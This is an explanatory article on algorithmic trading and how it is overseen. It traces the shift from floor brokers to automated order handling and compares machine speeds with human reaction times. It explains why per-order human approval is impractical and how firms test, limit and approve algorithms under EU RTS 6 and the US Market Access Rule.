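# Algorithmic trading: oversight of machine decisions that no person reviews one by one

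## How trading came to run without approval of each order

In algorithmic trading, a computer sets at least one parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. It ranges from software that spreads a pension fund's sale over an afternoon to high-frequency trading, which depends on very fast reactions and sends a very large number of orders, most of them soon cancelled. In large share markets, such software now produces most orders, and nobody reviews each one before it takes effect. Firms, exchanges and regulators instead control the orders by testing the software, putting automatic limits on what it may send, keeping a switch that stops it, pausing the market when prices move too far, and searching the records afterwards for manipulation or malfunction.

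On the trading floors of the 1970s, people handled every sizable order. Their role shrank one task at a time over about thirty years, mostly because of cost.

### Exchanges, orders and the people between them

An exchange is a marketplace whose members buy and sell shares or other instruments under common rules. Investors who are not members trade there through a broker, a firm that trades on their behalf for a commission. An order is an instruction to buy or sell, either at once at the best price available (a market order) or only at a price the client sets or better (a limit order). A limit order stays open if no one will yet trade at that price.

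The waiting limit orders make up the order book, which ranks bids to buy from the highest price down and offers to sell from the lowest price up. The spread is the gap between the best bid and the best offer. A market maker is a trader who keeps both a bid and an offer in the market, earns the spread when others trade against both, and bears the risk that the price moves between the two trades.

Large orders are difficult to trade because they can move the price. Suppose the best offer is 300 shares at $20.05 and the next is 500 shares at $20.08. A market order to buy 800 shares takes both and pushes up the price. An investor who wants 200,000 shares therefore has good reason not to show the whole amount at once. A trader or a piece of software can split the client's original order, called the parent order, into smaller ones, called child orders.

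### A large order on the floor, about 1975

Suppose a portfolio manager at a pension fund decided to sell 20,000 shares of a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). The manager told the fund's own trader, who telephoned a broker. Another trader at the broker's trading desk, called "upstairs" because it was away from the exchange floor, then had to choose how to sell the shares.

The desk could negotiate a sale by telephoning other institutions until it had found buyers for most of the shares, perhaps buying the rest for the firm's own account, and settling on one price for the whole block. Upstairs brokers then "crossed" the block on the floor, as the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* describes, meaning they brought buyer and seller to the exchange already matched. As block trading grew, trades of 10,000 shares or more rose from 2.1 percent of NYSE dollar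 volume at the end of 1964 to 14.8 percent in the third quarter of 1970, according to *Characteristics and Price Impacts of Block Trading in Common Stock* (1971), a study by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator.

Negotiation sometimes failed because people did not agree. The president of a mutual fund adviser told the SEC about a broker who tried to combine the shares of every institutional seller of one stock into a single block of 1,250,000 shares. One adviser insisted on selling its holding in small pieces through brokers it chose itself. The block sale failed, all the sellers sold their shares separately in the market, and the price fell badly.

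The desk could instead have a floor broker "work" the order, exposing it to the market bit by bit. Keith and Grody's *Electronic Automation at the New York Stock Exchange* and Hasbrouck, Sofianos and Sosebee's *New York Stock Exchange Systems and Trading Procedures* (1993) describe this route, which large orders still took in the early 1990s. The desk telephoned the firm's booth at the edge of the floor. A clerk paged the floor broker, who called back from a telephone on the floor, took down the order and walked it to the stock's trading post. The specialist, an exchange member in charge of the stock, stood there with a crowd of other brokers. The specialist ran the auction, held limit orders left by other brokers, and was obliged to bid or offer personally when nobody else would at a reasonable price. The floor broker judged the mood of the crowd and decided how much to sell, when, and at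 what price. When the two sides agreed, an exchange employee within earshot marked the trade on a machine-readable card, and the price went out on the ticker.

At least six people besides the portfolio manager had by then seen the order or the trade: the fund's trader, the trader at the broker's desk, the clerk, the floor broker, the specialist and the reporter. None of them had the job of approving the order, but it could not move without them, so several people had a chance to notice an absurd price or a misplaced zero. The floor had one true instance of per-decision review, in which a person looks at each decision and approves it before it takes effect. Under the rules that Hasbrouck and colleagues recorded, a Floor Official had to approve any trade priced too far from the last one. The limit was one dollar for a stock under $20 and two dollars for a more expensive one.

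### The steps that took people out

**Electronic delivery of orders.** The NYSE automated the delivery of orders first. Its most ambitious early plan, Centaur, would have had floor brokers carry terminals with batteries strapped to their belts, but it failed. Keith and Grody illustrate the mood of the time with a leading broker who found new cross-hatching on his order forms, tore them up in the middle of the floor and refused to trade until the old forms came back. A more modest system, Designated Order Turnaround (DOT), succeeded. Its designers sketched it in an afternoon. DOT sent an order over a data line from the broker's office to the trading post, which received it on a card much like the tickets specialists already used. The NYSE's *The Central Market System* (1976) dates the pilot to March 1, 1976, with three firms and only market orders for 100 shares.

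DOT made small orders cheap to deliver, since no clerk had to take a call and no broker had to walk the order across the floor. The exchange needed the capacity. In 1968, about 15 million shares a day had overwhelmed its member firms with paperwork, and by early 1976 daily volume was above 30 million. The exchange deliberately left the decision to trade with people. The NYSE wrote that it would automate the parts of its market that did not depend on human judgment, and its chairman was still defending that policy in 1980.

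In 1984 a successor, SuperDot, began taking larger orders. In 1992 about 75 percent of orders reached the specialists through it, but these made up only 28 percent of the shares traded, because brokers still walked big orders to the post. Even the electronic orders waited on a screen until specialists acted on them, since they "still had to basically press the button", as the economist Larry Harris told the SEC Historical Society. DOT mattered mainly because, once most orders arrived electronically, a computer could match them as well as deliver them. An earlier attempt to give specialists an electronic order book had failed, in Keith and Grody's account, partly because too few orders arrived in electronic form.

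**Electronic trading networks.** Other markets took that step sooner. Instinet was already letting institutions trade directly with one another by computer when the NYSE began its DOT pilot, and more such networks followed in the 1990s. These networks keep the order book in a computer and match each new order against it by fixed rules, usually best price first and then earliest arrival, without a specialist, floor broker or reporter.

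Automated trading appealed because it promised to cut costs. Keith and Grody had defended the NYSE's floor by arguing that buyers and sellers who meet directly save the spread that a dealer would otherwise take. The same argument favored matching them by computer, with nobody at the post to pay, though Keith and Grody had not meant to take it that far. When the exchanges linked their floors in 1978, the link carried orders electronically to a teletype machine, which printed them on paper for a specialist. Bill Lupien, who had proposed the link from the Pacific exchange, said that automatic execution would have been possible but the NYSE did not want it. By the time Rauterberg and Mahoney surveyed US share markets, automated matching had mostly replaced trading face to face or by telephone, and firms running algorithms had overtaken the specialists as suppliers of bids and offers.

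**Decimal pricing.** US share prices used to move in fractions of a dollar, most recently sixteenths, or 6.25 cents (The Washington Times, 2003). In 2001 the minimum step, called the tick, fell to one cent. This cut the value to a market maker of the smallest possible spread on 1,000 shares from $62.50 to $10. With margins that thin, market making is profitable only if each trade costs almost nothing to make, which favors software over salaried people.

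The one-cent tick also made it riskier to show a large order and more useful to split it into small pieces, because a rival could now get ahead of a big buyer by bidding one cent more instead of 6.25 cents more. The GAO's *Securities Markets* (2005), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that, on balance, trading costs had fallen significantly for both institutions and small investors, although it also recorded concerns that smaller ticks had made trading harder and more expensive for mutual funds and pension plans.

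Block trading shrank in the same decade. Markets Media reported figures from the broker ITG in which blocks fell from 30 percent of dollar volume in NYSE stocks in 2004 to nearly 15 percent about six years later. The switch to decimal prices can explain only part of that drop, because the figures start three years after the switch and private trading venues that hide orders were drawing large trades away over the same period. The tick may shrink again. The SEC adopted a half-cent tick for some stocks in 2024, but TradeInformer's *SEC extends NMS relief to November 2027, proposes scrapping trade-through rule* reports that firms need not comply until November 2027.

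In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, a set of rules for the US "national market system". Its core, Rule 611, requires markets and brokers that execute orders to have procedures to prevent trade-throughs. A trade-through occurs when, for example, one exchange offers a share at $20.05 and another market sells it to a customer at $20.07. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) restates that the rule protects a quotation only if others can reach it immediately and automatically.

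A price that a specialist had to confirm by hand was therefore unprotected, and other markets could ignore it. An exchange that wanted its prices protected had to let computers trade against them without a person's approval. Brokers now needed to know the best price on every exchange at the moment of each trade, and to send orders to several exchanges at once when one did not have enough shares. Clerks could not do this by telephone, so brokers needed routing software.

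In June 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind the rule, arguing that it has raised costs and scattered trading over too many exchanges, and that fast links between markets have made it unnecessary. Paul Atkins, who dissented from the rule as a commissioner in 2005, is now the SEC's chairman. A senior official expected the repeal in the first quarter of 2027, according to *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026). In its proposal, the SEC takes automated trading as given and considers whether a rule that helped to bring it about is still useful.

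**Servers beside the exchange.** Once computers held the order books, the firm whose message arrived first got the trade. Messages take time to travel along a cable, so firms began to rent space for their servers in or next to the exchange's data center, an arrangement called co-location. It matters most to market makers. When news moves the price of a share, a quicker trader can buy at a market maker's old price before the market maker's cancellation arrives. A market maker with a nearby server loses money this way less often, so it can quote a narrower spread. Its competitors then have to co-locate too, or quote wider spreads and lose business. Having a person approve each new quote would add far more delay than the shorter cable removes.

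### The same order today

A fund manager who wants to sell 200,000 shares now enters the decision in an order management system. According to slides by Beason and Wahal (2020), the system combines requests from several funds in the same group into one order and passes it through a compliance stage. The order then moves to an execution management system, and from there to one or more brokers and, at each broker, to a particular algorithm.

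The people involved still settle a good deal. A portfolio manager decides what to sell and how much. A trader usually picks the broker and the algorithm and sets its bounds, for instance a finishing time, a limit price and a degree of urgency. Choosing the algorithm amounts to choosing a goal. Coalition Greenwich found that the most popular ones in US shares in 2020 were implementation shortfall, VWAP and "dark only". An implementation shortfall algorithm tries to keep the final average price close to the market price at the moment of the decision. A dark-only algorithm uses only venues that do not display orders. VWAP stands for volume-weighted average price, the average over all the market's trades in a period with each price counted in proportion to the shares that changed hands at it:

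VWAP = (p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ) / (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

where p is the price of each trade and v its number of shares. To stay near this average, a simple VWAP algorithm copies the market's usual rhythm. If 8 percent of a day's volume normally trades in the first half hour, it aims to sell 8 percent of the parent order, or 16,000 shares, in that half hour. It does so through child orders of perhaps a few hundred shares, and for each one the software sets the price, the venue, how long the order stands and whether other traders can see it.

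Beason and Wahal studied four standard algorithms that 961 clients of one large provider used between 2012 and 2016. The clients placed 2.3 million parent orders, which the algorithms turned into 300 million child submissions, about 130 for each parent. The parent orders totaled $675 billion of shares, while the child orders totaled $2.1 trillion. Much of the difference must come from orders that the software cancelled and sent again at another price or to another venue.

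The algorithm now decides what the floor broker used to decide, which is how much to sell now and at what price. The clerk, the specialist and the reporter have no counterpart in this process. A trader can watch the parent order's progress on a screen and stop it, but never sees most of the child orders as separate decisions. A commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes today's trader as someone who builds or configures the machines. Some markets and some very large trades still involve a person in the negotiation.

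### What EU law counts as algorithmic trading

Article 4(1)(39) of MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment firms and trading venues, defines algorithmic trading as trading where a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order "with limited or no human intervention". These parameters include whether to start the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after submission. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to a venue, confirm them, process them without determining any trading parameter, or deal with completed trades. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2020) sets out the definition in full.

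A firm that engages in algorithmic trading must notify its supervisor and comply with RTS 6, the EU regulation that sets the controls such firms must have. Some firms have therefore argued that they do not engage in algorithmic trading. Their software proposes orders, but a trader must authorize them, one at a time or in batches, before they reach the market. The firms consider this more than limited human intervention.

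ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 26, 2026) rejects the argument because an algorithm still determined one or more of the order's parameters, even though a trader authorized the order. In ESMA's view, human involvement takes an order outside the definition only when people have determined all the parameters. Software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity does not count as algorithmic trading if the trader then places the order without an algorithm. Software that splits up a large order does count, as does a "smart" router that changes anything about the order other than its destination.

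Under Article 18 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, a system has no or limited human intervention if it makes decisions at any one of the stages of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order according to preset parameters. A system that generates orders this way meets the definition even if a trader studies each proposed order and rejects half of them, because the system has already made a decision by then. One can object that this leaves the words about human intervention with little effect, since such a trader is surely intervening. ESMA's briefing is not binding, so a court could still read the directive differently, but it would have to address the definition in Article 18.

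A practical argument also supports ESMA's view. The click shows that someone let the order through, but not that they could judge the price and quantity on the screen in the time available. If they could not, the firm still needs the testing and automatic limits that RTS 6 requires.

The separate definition of high-frequency trading gives individual approval more weight. It has three parts: infrastructure to reduce delay, such as co-location; high message rates; and a system that determines orders without human intervention "for individual trades or orders". A firm where a person gave real approval to each order would therefore fall outside this definition, though its trading would still count as algorithmic. Hardly any firm could do this in practice, because the approvals would make its trading too slow.

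The briefing adds that professional trading without computer algorithms "can be considered an exception nowadays", but gives no percentage. The statement is less striking than it sounds because the definition is broad enough to include a fund whose trader makes every investment decision personally but sells through a VWAP algorithm.

### How much trading is algorithmic

Algorithmic trading's share of the same market can differ widely depending on whether it is measured by trades, orders or firms. ESMA's 2020 review has the most systematic official figures for the EU, collected from 52 trading venues in 24 countries. They cover 2018 and 2019, so they are old by the standards of this industry.

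| EU market | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | High-frequency trading as a share of trading | About 60 percent |
| Shares | High-frequency trading as a share of quoted order volume | About 50 to 70 percent |
| Bonds | Other algorithmic trading as a share of trading | Very little until mid-2019, then a peak of about 80 percent in the third quarter |
| Derivatives, including futures | Non-algorithmic trading as a share of trades | About 70 percent in the fourth quarter of 2019 |
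| Derivatives, including futures | Source of orders | Mostly algorithmic firms, chiefly high-frequency ones |

The equity figures leave out algorithmic trading that is not high-frequency, so the full algorithmic share was higher than 60 percent. In derivatives, machines sent most of the orders but people still made most of the trades, because market makers' computers constantly renew their quotes, and most quotes never lead to a trade. The bond figures need caution because they swing from almost nothing to 80 percent within a few months. Traders' habits alone are unlikely to explain that, and part of it may reflect a change in how venues or their members classified orders.

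On the largest EU venues, typically between 42 and 60 percent of member firms had notified supervisors that they traded algorithmically, compared with fewer than 10 percent on some regional exchanges.

These sources have no equivalent figures for currencies. ESMA's survey covered shares, bonds and derivatives. Banks and dealers do most spot currency trading directly with each other and with clients, rather than on exchanges. ESMA interprets MiFID II's duties on algorithmic trading as applying only to trading venues, so the notifications and venue records behind the EU figures do not cover this off-exchange trading.

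## Speed and volume compared with human reaction time

Simple reaction time is how long a person takes to give a known response to an expected signal, such as pressing a key when a light comes on. For healthy adults it is usually 200 to 250 milliseconds. Recognizing a problem takes longer because the person does not know what is coming and has to choose a response. A driver surprised by an obstacle typically needs about a second and a half to start braking. Diagnosing what has gone wrong and why can take minutes or hours in a complex system, and Knight Capital's faulty software traded for 45 minutes in 2012 before the firm stopped it. Approving an order is closer to recognition than to simple reaction, since the reviewer must at least read the price and quantity and compare them with the market.

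Trading firms measure latency, the time between an event and a system's response to it, in microseconds (millionths of a second). The NYSE took a median of roughly 30 microseconds to process a message on its busiest days of early 2025 (Basar, 2025, *ICE Processed More than 1 Trillion Messages in a Day*). Trading firms' own systems can be faster still. Maciejewski (2026, *Packets, Transactions and Queues*) found that a receiver, the program that reads an exchange's data feed, updated its copy of the order book in about 1 microsecond. The full reaction takes longer because it also includes choosing a trade and sending the order. The data came from the Chicago futures exchange CME, where the computer that matches orders often handled consecutive transactions within a fraction of a microsecond of each other.

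The speed of light limits how fast trading signals can travel over long distances. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) gives 3,940 microseconds as the time light takes to travel between Chicago and New Jersey, where the main US share exchanges keep their computers.

| Event | Time in microseconds | How many fit into a quarter of a second |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver updates its order book | About 1 | 250,000 |
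| NYSE processes a message | About 30 | 8,300 |
| Light travels from New Jersey to Chicago | 3,940 | 63 |
| Person reacts to an expected signal | 200,000 to 250,000 | 1 |
| Driver starts braking for a surprise | About 1,500,000 | None |

The human response times are round figures, but even if the true times were a tenth as long, the exchange would still process hundreds of messages in the time a person takes to press a key.

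### Why a pause for approval loses money

Market makers co-locate to reduce the risk of trading at outdated prices, and the same risk makes it expensive to pause for approval. Suppose a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at $20.05 when index futures jump in Chicago, making each share worth $20.10. The offer is now stale, meaning that it no longer reflects public information, and a buyer who reaches it before the market maker cancels it gains five cents a share, or $50. If the market maker's software must wait a second for someone to approve the cancellation, the shares can be sold before the approval arrives, even if the approval is correct. A buyer that waits for approval to trade also misses the offer.

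Economists call this latency arbitrage. Budish, Cramton and Shim showed in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) that it would persist even if every firm saw the news at the same instant and had identical technology, because an exchange that processes messages one at a time has to put one firm first. Each firm still gains by becoming slightly faster than the rest, however fast they all are already.

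A firm could let its software cancel quotes freely and require human approval only for new ones. This would protect it from stale quotes, but after every price change it would be out of the market until someone approved the next quote, and its competitors would take the business.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured how often firms race in this way. Ordinary market data show only the winners, since an order that arrives too late never changes the order book. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, where two of the three worked, used its legal powers to obtain every message about FTSE 350 shares between the London Stock Exchange and its traders, including the rejections sent to the losers. The data covered 43 trading days between August and October 2015 and contained about 2.2 billion messages.

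"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" defines a race as two or more participants going for the same quote, either to trade against it or to cancel it, with at least one trying to trade and some succeeding while others fail. The messages must also arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been responding to the first. That window is the exchange's own response time, typically about 150 microseconds, plus the fastest reaction by any trader in the data, which was 29 microseconds, with the total capped at 500 microseconds.

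The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner beat the first loser by 79 microseconds on average, and most often by only 5 to 10. In about 4 percent of races, the loser's message had reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. All the races in one share took up 0.043 seconds of the day, less time than a single human reaction takes, yet they accounted for about 22 percent of its trading volume. In about 90 percent of races, the winner was a firm that traded against the quote, and in the rest, the firm that had posted the quote cancelled it in time.

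The average race was worth about £2. Together, the races cost about half a basis point of the value traded, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Other investors pay this through wider spreads. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that eliminating these races would lower trading costs, measured by the spread, by 17 percent. They also estimated that the races are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The worldwide figure is much less reliable than the 17 percent estimate because it extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange.

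A firm can be slower than the leaders and still make markets. Six firms won 82 percent of the races, but participants outside the top six had supplied 58 percent of the shares traded in them. In a version of the Budish model, a slow firm can lose every race and still break even if the spread on its other trades covers the losses. But the participants outside the top six were presumably slow only compared with other machines. If a person takes a full second to decide whether to cancel a quote, the quote is exposed to every price change in that second. Even fast market makers may react to the risk by offering less, a prediction that *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) sets out to test.

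### How many people full review would need

Lynn Martin, the president of NYSE Group, said in October 2025 that a peak day that April had brought 1.2 trillion order messages, compared with about 350 billion on a volatile day four years earlier. Roytburg (2025), in *AI trading is flooding Wall Street*, quotes Martin correctly but opens by presenting the peak as the normal daily volume. Days above one trillion messages are very rare. NYSE's owner, Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), reported two in its review of 2025, and the third in the exchange's history came in 2026, according to Basar (2026), in *U.S. Exchanges Handle Record Volumes*. ICE puts the record slightly lower, at "more than 1.1 trillion", in *The New York Stock Exchange Leads with Seven of the 10 Largest* (2025).

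A regular US trading session lasts 6.5 hours, or 23,400 seconds. Spread evenly over it, Martin's figure gives

1,200,000,000,000 messages ÷ 23,400 seconds ≈ 51 million messages per second.

At one second per message, reviewing them all would take about 51 million people working without a break, nearly a third of everyone employed in the United States. ICE's lower record would take about 47 million people, and the volatile day four years earlier about 15 million. One second is barely enough to read an order, and at ten seconds per message the peak day would take more than 500 million reviewers.

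Most of these messages never lead to a trade. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi, 2026) studied Pfizer shares from December 2023 to December 2025. About 97 percent of the events in the order book were orders being added or cancelled, and about 2 percent were trades. If NYSE's messages divided the same way, reviewing only the trades would still take about a million people. The review would also come too late to count as approval, since nobody knows which orders will trade until they have.

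Market activity is also spread unevenly over the session. When the US Federal Reserve published an interest-rate statement, the flow of data packets for three futures contracts rose between 4.6 and 9.8 times within a second, according to *Adapting the Actor Model of Concurrency for High-Frequency Trading* (2026). A staff large enough to review the average volume would fall behind when prices were moving most.

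The calculation covers how many reviewers would be needed, but the speed of each reviewer is a separate limit. The 2.2 billion messages in the race study, from London in 2015, averaged about 1,700 per second across all 350 shares. If the messages had arrived evenly and each had taken one second to read, 1,700 people could have read them all, and the industry could have hired that many. But each order would still have reached the exchange at least a second late and lost any race it was in.

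*Illusion of Control*, a paper on human oversight in finance, argues that limits on how much people can process, and how quickly, make such oversight fragile in fast markets. It proposes automatic controls that pass only ambiguous cases to a person, which could solve the problem of volume. If one message in a million were ambiguous, NYSE's peak day would produce about 51 cases a second, which a modest staff could read. But people would respond no faster, so each ambiguous order would have to wait while software managed the firm's other orders.

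### What slower markets would change

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming messages. The best-known one, at the US exchange IEX, lasts 350 microseconds, about one seven-hundredth of human reaction time. It protects orders whose price follows the wider market, because the exchange can update that price before a faster trader's order gets through.

Lengthening a delay that applies to every message would not give firms time for human approval. Even if every message had to wait a minute, a firm that sent its order at once would still arrive ahead of one that first spent a second on approval. Some proposals would delay only the orders that trade against waiting quotes and let cancellations through immediately. If that delay lasted several seconds, a person could approve a cancellation in time. But the firms sending the delayed orders would still be racing each other,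 and market makers could withdraw quotes that someone had already tried to accept.

Neither type of speed bump directly reduces the number of messages, so reviewing them would take as many people as before unless traders chose to send fewer.

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a more thorough change, frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, treat them as simultaneous, and execute trades at a single price that balances supply and demand. In the earlier example, the firms that want the stale offer at $20.05 would gain nothing by arriving first and would have to outbid each other, which would push the price toward $20.10. The market maker could also avoid the trade by cancelling the offer at any time before the interval ended.

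Auctions held every tenth of a second could end the race between machines, but they would not give a person time to approve anything, because even a simple human reaction takes longer. Auctions a minute apart would leave enough time for a quick check. They would also reduce the volume of quotes, because nobody would need to revise one many times between auctions.

In an imaginary market of 10,000 stocks, 20 firms each enter one bid and one offer per stock in every auction. With one auction a minute, a 6.5-hour session would produce 156 million orders, and reviewing them at one second each would take about 6,700 people. With ten auctions a second, it would take about 4 million. At the slower pace, a person could review an order in time, and the number of reviewers would depend on the cost of hiring them. But each reviewer would have to approve 23,400 orders a day, which leaves little room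 for judgment.

One drawback of the slower pace is that investors would wait up to a minute to trade while prices moved in related markets. An exchange that made the change alone could also lose orders to competitors that still traded continuously. Existing auctions of this type are small additions to continuous trading. The exchange operator Cboe runs periodic auctions in US shares, and its *Market Metrics That Matter* (2025) reports a record of 1,000 auctions in one day in November 2025, with an average trade of 210 shares that month. If each auction produced one trade of average size, about 210,000 shares changed hands on the record day, compared with 7 billion on NYSE's busiest day that year.

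## What people approve instead: design, testing and deployment

People at trading firms make most of their decisions before trading begins. They choose the strategy, which is the rule that determines when the software buys and sells. They also set its parameters, the numbers inside that rule, such as how wide a spread to quote or how many shares to hold at most. They decide how much of the firm's capital the strategy may risk, when it goes live and when it needs changing. They can take days over any of these decisions.

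A small staff can oversee a very large number of orders by reviewing each version of an algorithm instead of each order. The four execution algorithms that Beason and Wahal studied sent about 300 million child orders over roughly five years. If the provider had changed each algorithm once a month, a single reviewer would have had 240 new versions to approve and could have spent a week on each. Each version would have produced 1.25 million orders on average. Software faults also tend to recur under the same conditions, so fixing a fault found in testing can prevent it in all the orders that follow.

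A reviewer who mistakenly approves a bad algorithm can let through thousands of bad trades before anyone notices, whereas mistakenly approving a single order lets through only one.

### What traders watch, and what their colleagues may not see

Few outsiders have watched this work because high-frequency firms are secretive, as the sociologist Donald MacKenzie also found. Borch, Hansen and Lange, in *Markets, Bodies, Rhythms* (2015), drew on six weeks inside a Wall Street firm in spring 2014 and on interviews with 22 current or former high-frequency traders. They describe a quiet room, often with seven to ten desks some distance apart, where each trader sits behind several screens. In some firms, the software plays the sound of an old cash register when an algorithm earns a solid profit. The traders talk about code and programming tools, rarely about the market's moves, and even less about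 economic fundamentals.

High-frequency traders monitor running algorithms and develop new ones. When they step in, they mainly change an algorithm's settings or stop it, because individual orders go out too fast to follow. *Cognition in High-frequency Trading* argues that traders develop ways of staying aware that take into account the "costs of consciousness", which include the time that deliberate thought takes. It also argues that fast algorithms are necessarily "stupid", which helps explain why firms cannot automate everything, since somebody has to notice when a simple rule no longer suits the market.

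Supporters of high-frequency trading say that algorithms are less prone to emotional decisions than people, but *High-frequency Trader Subjectivity* argues that people remain relevant and that the work demands a different kind of trader. It is hard for traders to know when to intervene. They may be slow to switch off a strategy they built, but if they override it after every loss, they replace a tested rule with an untested guess.

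Lange (2016), in *Organizational Ignorance*, found that firms feared imitation so much that they also restricted what their own staff knew, dividing up and hiding knowledge of their strategies. She visited five high-frequency firms, for between a few hours and six weeks, and used 82 interviews with traders and others in the industry, including compliance officers and lawyers. The firms had some reason for secrecy, since an employee can download a firm's code in a few minutes. Lange also recounts a case in which former employees of the trading firm Citadel knew how its algorithms would react and used sham orders to exploit those reactions.

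Lange acknowledges that the firms controlled what she saw, so her account partly reflects how traders wanted to appear. Her fieldwork is also about a decade old. Still, such secrecy is a problem for any system of approval because fewer people can judge whether an algorithm is safe. *On studying algorithms ethnographically* treats trading algorithms as "objects of ignorance" for practitioners as well as researchers. Even someone who can read all of an algorithm's code cannot foresee everything it will do, because it trades against other firms' code. In a separate chapter based on fieldwork, Lange writes that high-frequency algorithms seem to interact in quite unpredictable ways. Reviewers therefore depend heavily on tests.

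### From test to limited release under RTS 6

The EU's rules for this process are in RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016). Before a firm releases a new market-making algorithm for French and German shares, for example, it must have a written method for developing and testing such software. The method must ensure that the algorithm behaves as intended, obeys the exchanges' rules, keeps working in stressed markets and does not contribute to disorderly trading. The firm must also be able to switch the algorithm off if necessary.

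The firm tests most of this in an environment separate from the one that sends its real orders. It may use an exchange's or software vendor's test environment, but it remains fully responsible for the testing. It also runs a conformance test, which checks that the algorithm reads the exchange's data properly and interacts as intended with its order-matching system. This test does not assess whether the trading strategy is sensible.

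A person designated by senior management must then authorize the release. RTS 6 also requires clear lines of accountability and a separation between trading desks and the staff who control risk and compliance. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and must stay in continuous contact with people who know the technical details. Risk and compliance staff must have enough authority to challenge the traders. A general understanding will seldom be enough to find a fault in the code, so their challenges are likely to concern what the firm tested, what it did not test and how much it could lose.

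Before the algorithm goes live, the firm limits the number of instruments it may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of venues it may use. The firm in the example might begin with five shares on one exchange and a maximum order of €10,000. The regulation's introductory text calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring at this stage, even if the algorithm has already worked well on another venue, but gives no figures or minimum period.

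This limited release lets the firm see how other traders respond to the new algorithm's orders while the possible loss is still modest. A laboratory test that replays yesterday's recorded market cannot show this, because the traders in the recording do not react to the new orders. The small trial may not reveal what happens at full size, since the effect of an order for 100,000 shares is hard to predict from an order for 100 that nobody notices.

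RTS 6 exempts an algorithm from the testing rules if it only makes investment decisions and people execute its orders by non-automated means. It would not qualify if a person approved its orders on a screen and an algorithm then executed them. These steps do not require a supervisor to approve the algorithm before release, so the firm examines its own algorithm. The FCA's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017) shows that the UK kept the same approval and testing duties after it left the EU.

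### Changes, large and small

Approval applies to a particular version of the software, and firms change their software often. Under RTS 6, a substantial update needs the same authorization as a new algorithm. A designated person must also review any proposed material change to the live trading environment, with larger changes reviewed more thoroughly. The firm must record what the change was, when it was made, who made it and who approved it. It must also tell the traders in charge of the algorithm and the risk and compliance staff about any change in what its systems do. A sound change can still fail if it is installed incorrectly, as when Knight Capital did not install new code on one of its servers in 2012.

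RTS 6 does not define a material change. ESMA's 2026 briefing describes it as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behavior, its risk profile or its compliance with the rules. The briefing suggests that firms consider retesting when they retrain a machine-learning component or change how the algorithm sets price or quantity, how it splits or routes orders, where it trades, its risk limits, or its suppliers and data feeds.

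The definition is broad, but people still have to decide which changes fall under it. Trading staff regularly recalibrate algorithms, adjusting parameters to fit recent data. Each decision about whether a recalibration falls under the definition can be reasonable, but ESMA warns that many small recalibrations could add up to a material change in a model's output that nobody has tested.

Imagine that a firm requires a new test whenever a parameter moves by more than 5 percent. An algorithm may hold at most 10,000 shares, and staff raise that limit by 2 percent each week. No weekly change reaches the threshold. After a year, however, the limit is

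10,000 × 1.02⁵² ≈ 28,000 shares.

The algorithm can now hold nearly three times as much as the firm tested. The firm could prevent this by comparing each new value with the last tested one instead of with last week's. The total change would then pass 5 percent in the third week and trigger a test. The comparison is harder when an algorithm has hundreds of parameters, because changes that are each within their limits can together alter its behavior. The firm can then run the current version and the last tested version on the same market data and compare the orders they produce. ESMA expects firms to manage the risk but does not prescribe a method.

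Markets change too, even when the software does not, so RTS 6 requires a stress test as part of an annual review. The firm checks that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months and, in a second test, twice the highest trading volume from the same period. ESMA regards the message test as fairly straightforward, but it accepts "a reasonable level of assurance" for the trading test because that test must cover everything from creating an order to processing the finished trade.

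The strictness of the message test depends on the period over which the firm counts messages. A firm whose busiest day brought 23.4 million messages in a 6.5-hour session received an average of 1,000 a second. If it doubles the daily total and spreads the messages evenly, it tests its systems at 2,000 a second. But a burst at five times the average rate, which is plausible after an interest-rate announcement, would bring 5,000. Doubling the busiest second would be a far more demanding test. Whichever counting period the firm uses, a quiet half year lowers the standard for the next test.

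The annual review produces a validation report on the algorithms, the approval process, the plans for operating in an emergency, and overall compliance. The risk management function writes it with help from technical staff, any internal auditors check it, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies found. ESMA wants the underlying self-assessment to go through RTS 6 article by article and clearly explain the firm's conclusion on compliance. This makes omissions easier to spot, but it may also encourage staff to reuse the previous year's answers.

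### The chief executive's certificate

In the United States, the Market Access Rule requires a broker with direct access to a market to review its risk controls at least once a year and document the review. Its chief executive, or an equivalent officer, must personally certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. This certification covers the controls around the algorithms, not any particular strategy. People who design or significantly modify trading algorithms at brokers must also register with FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator.

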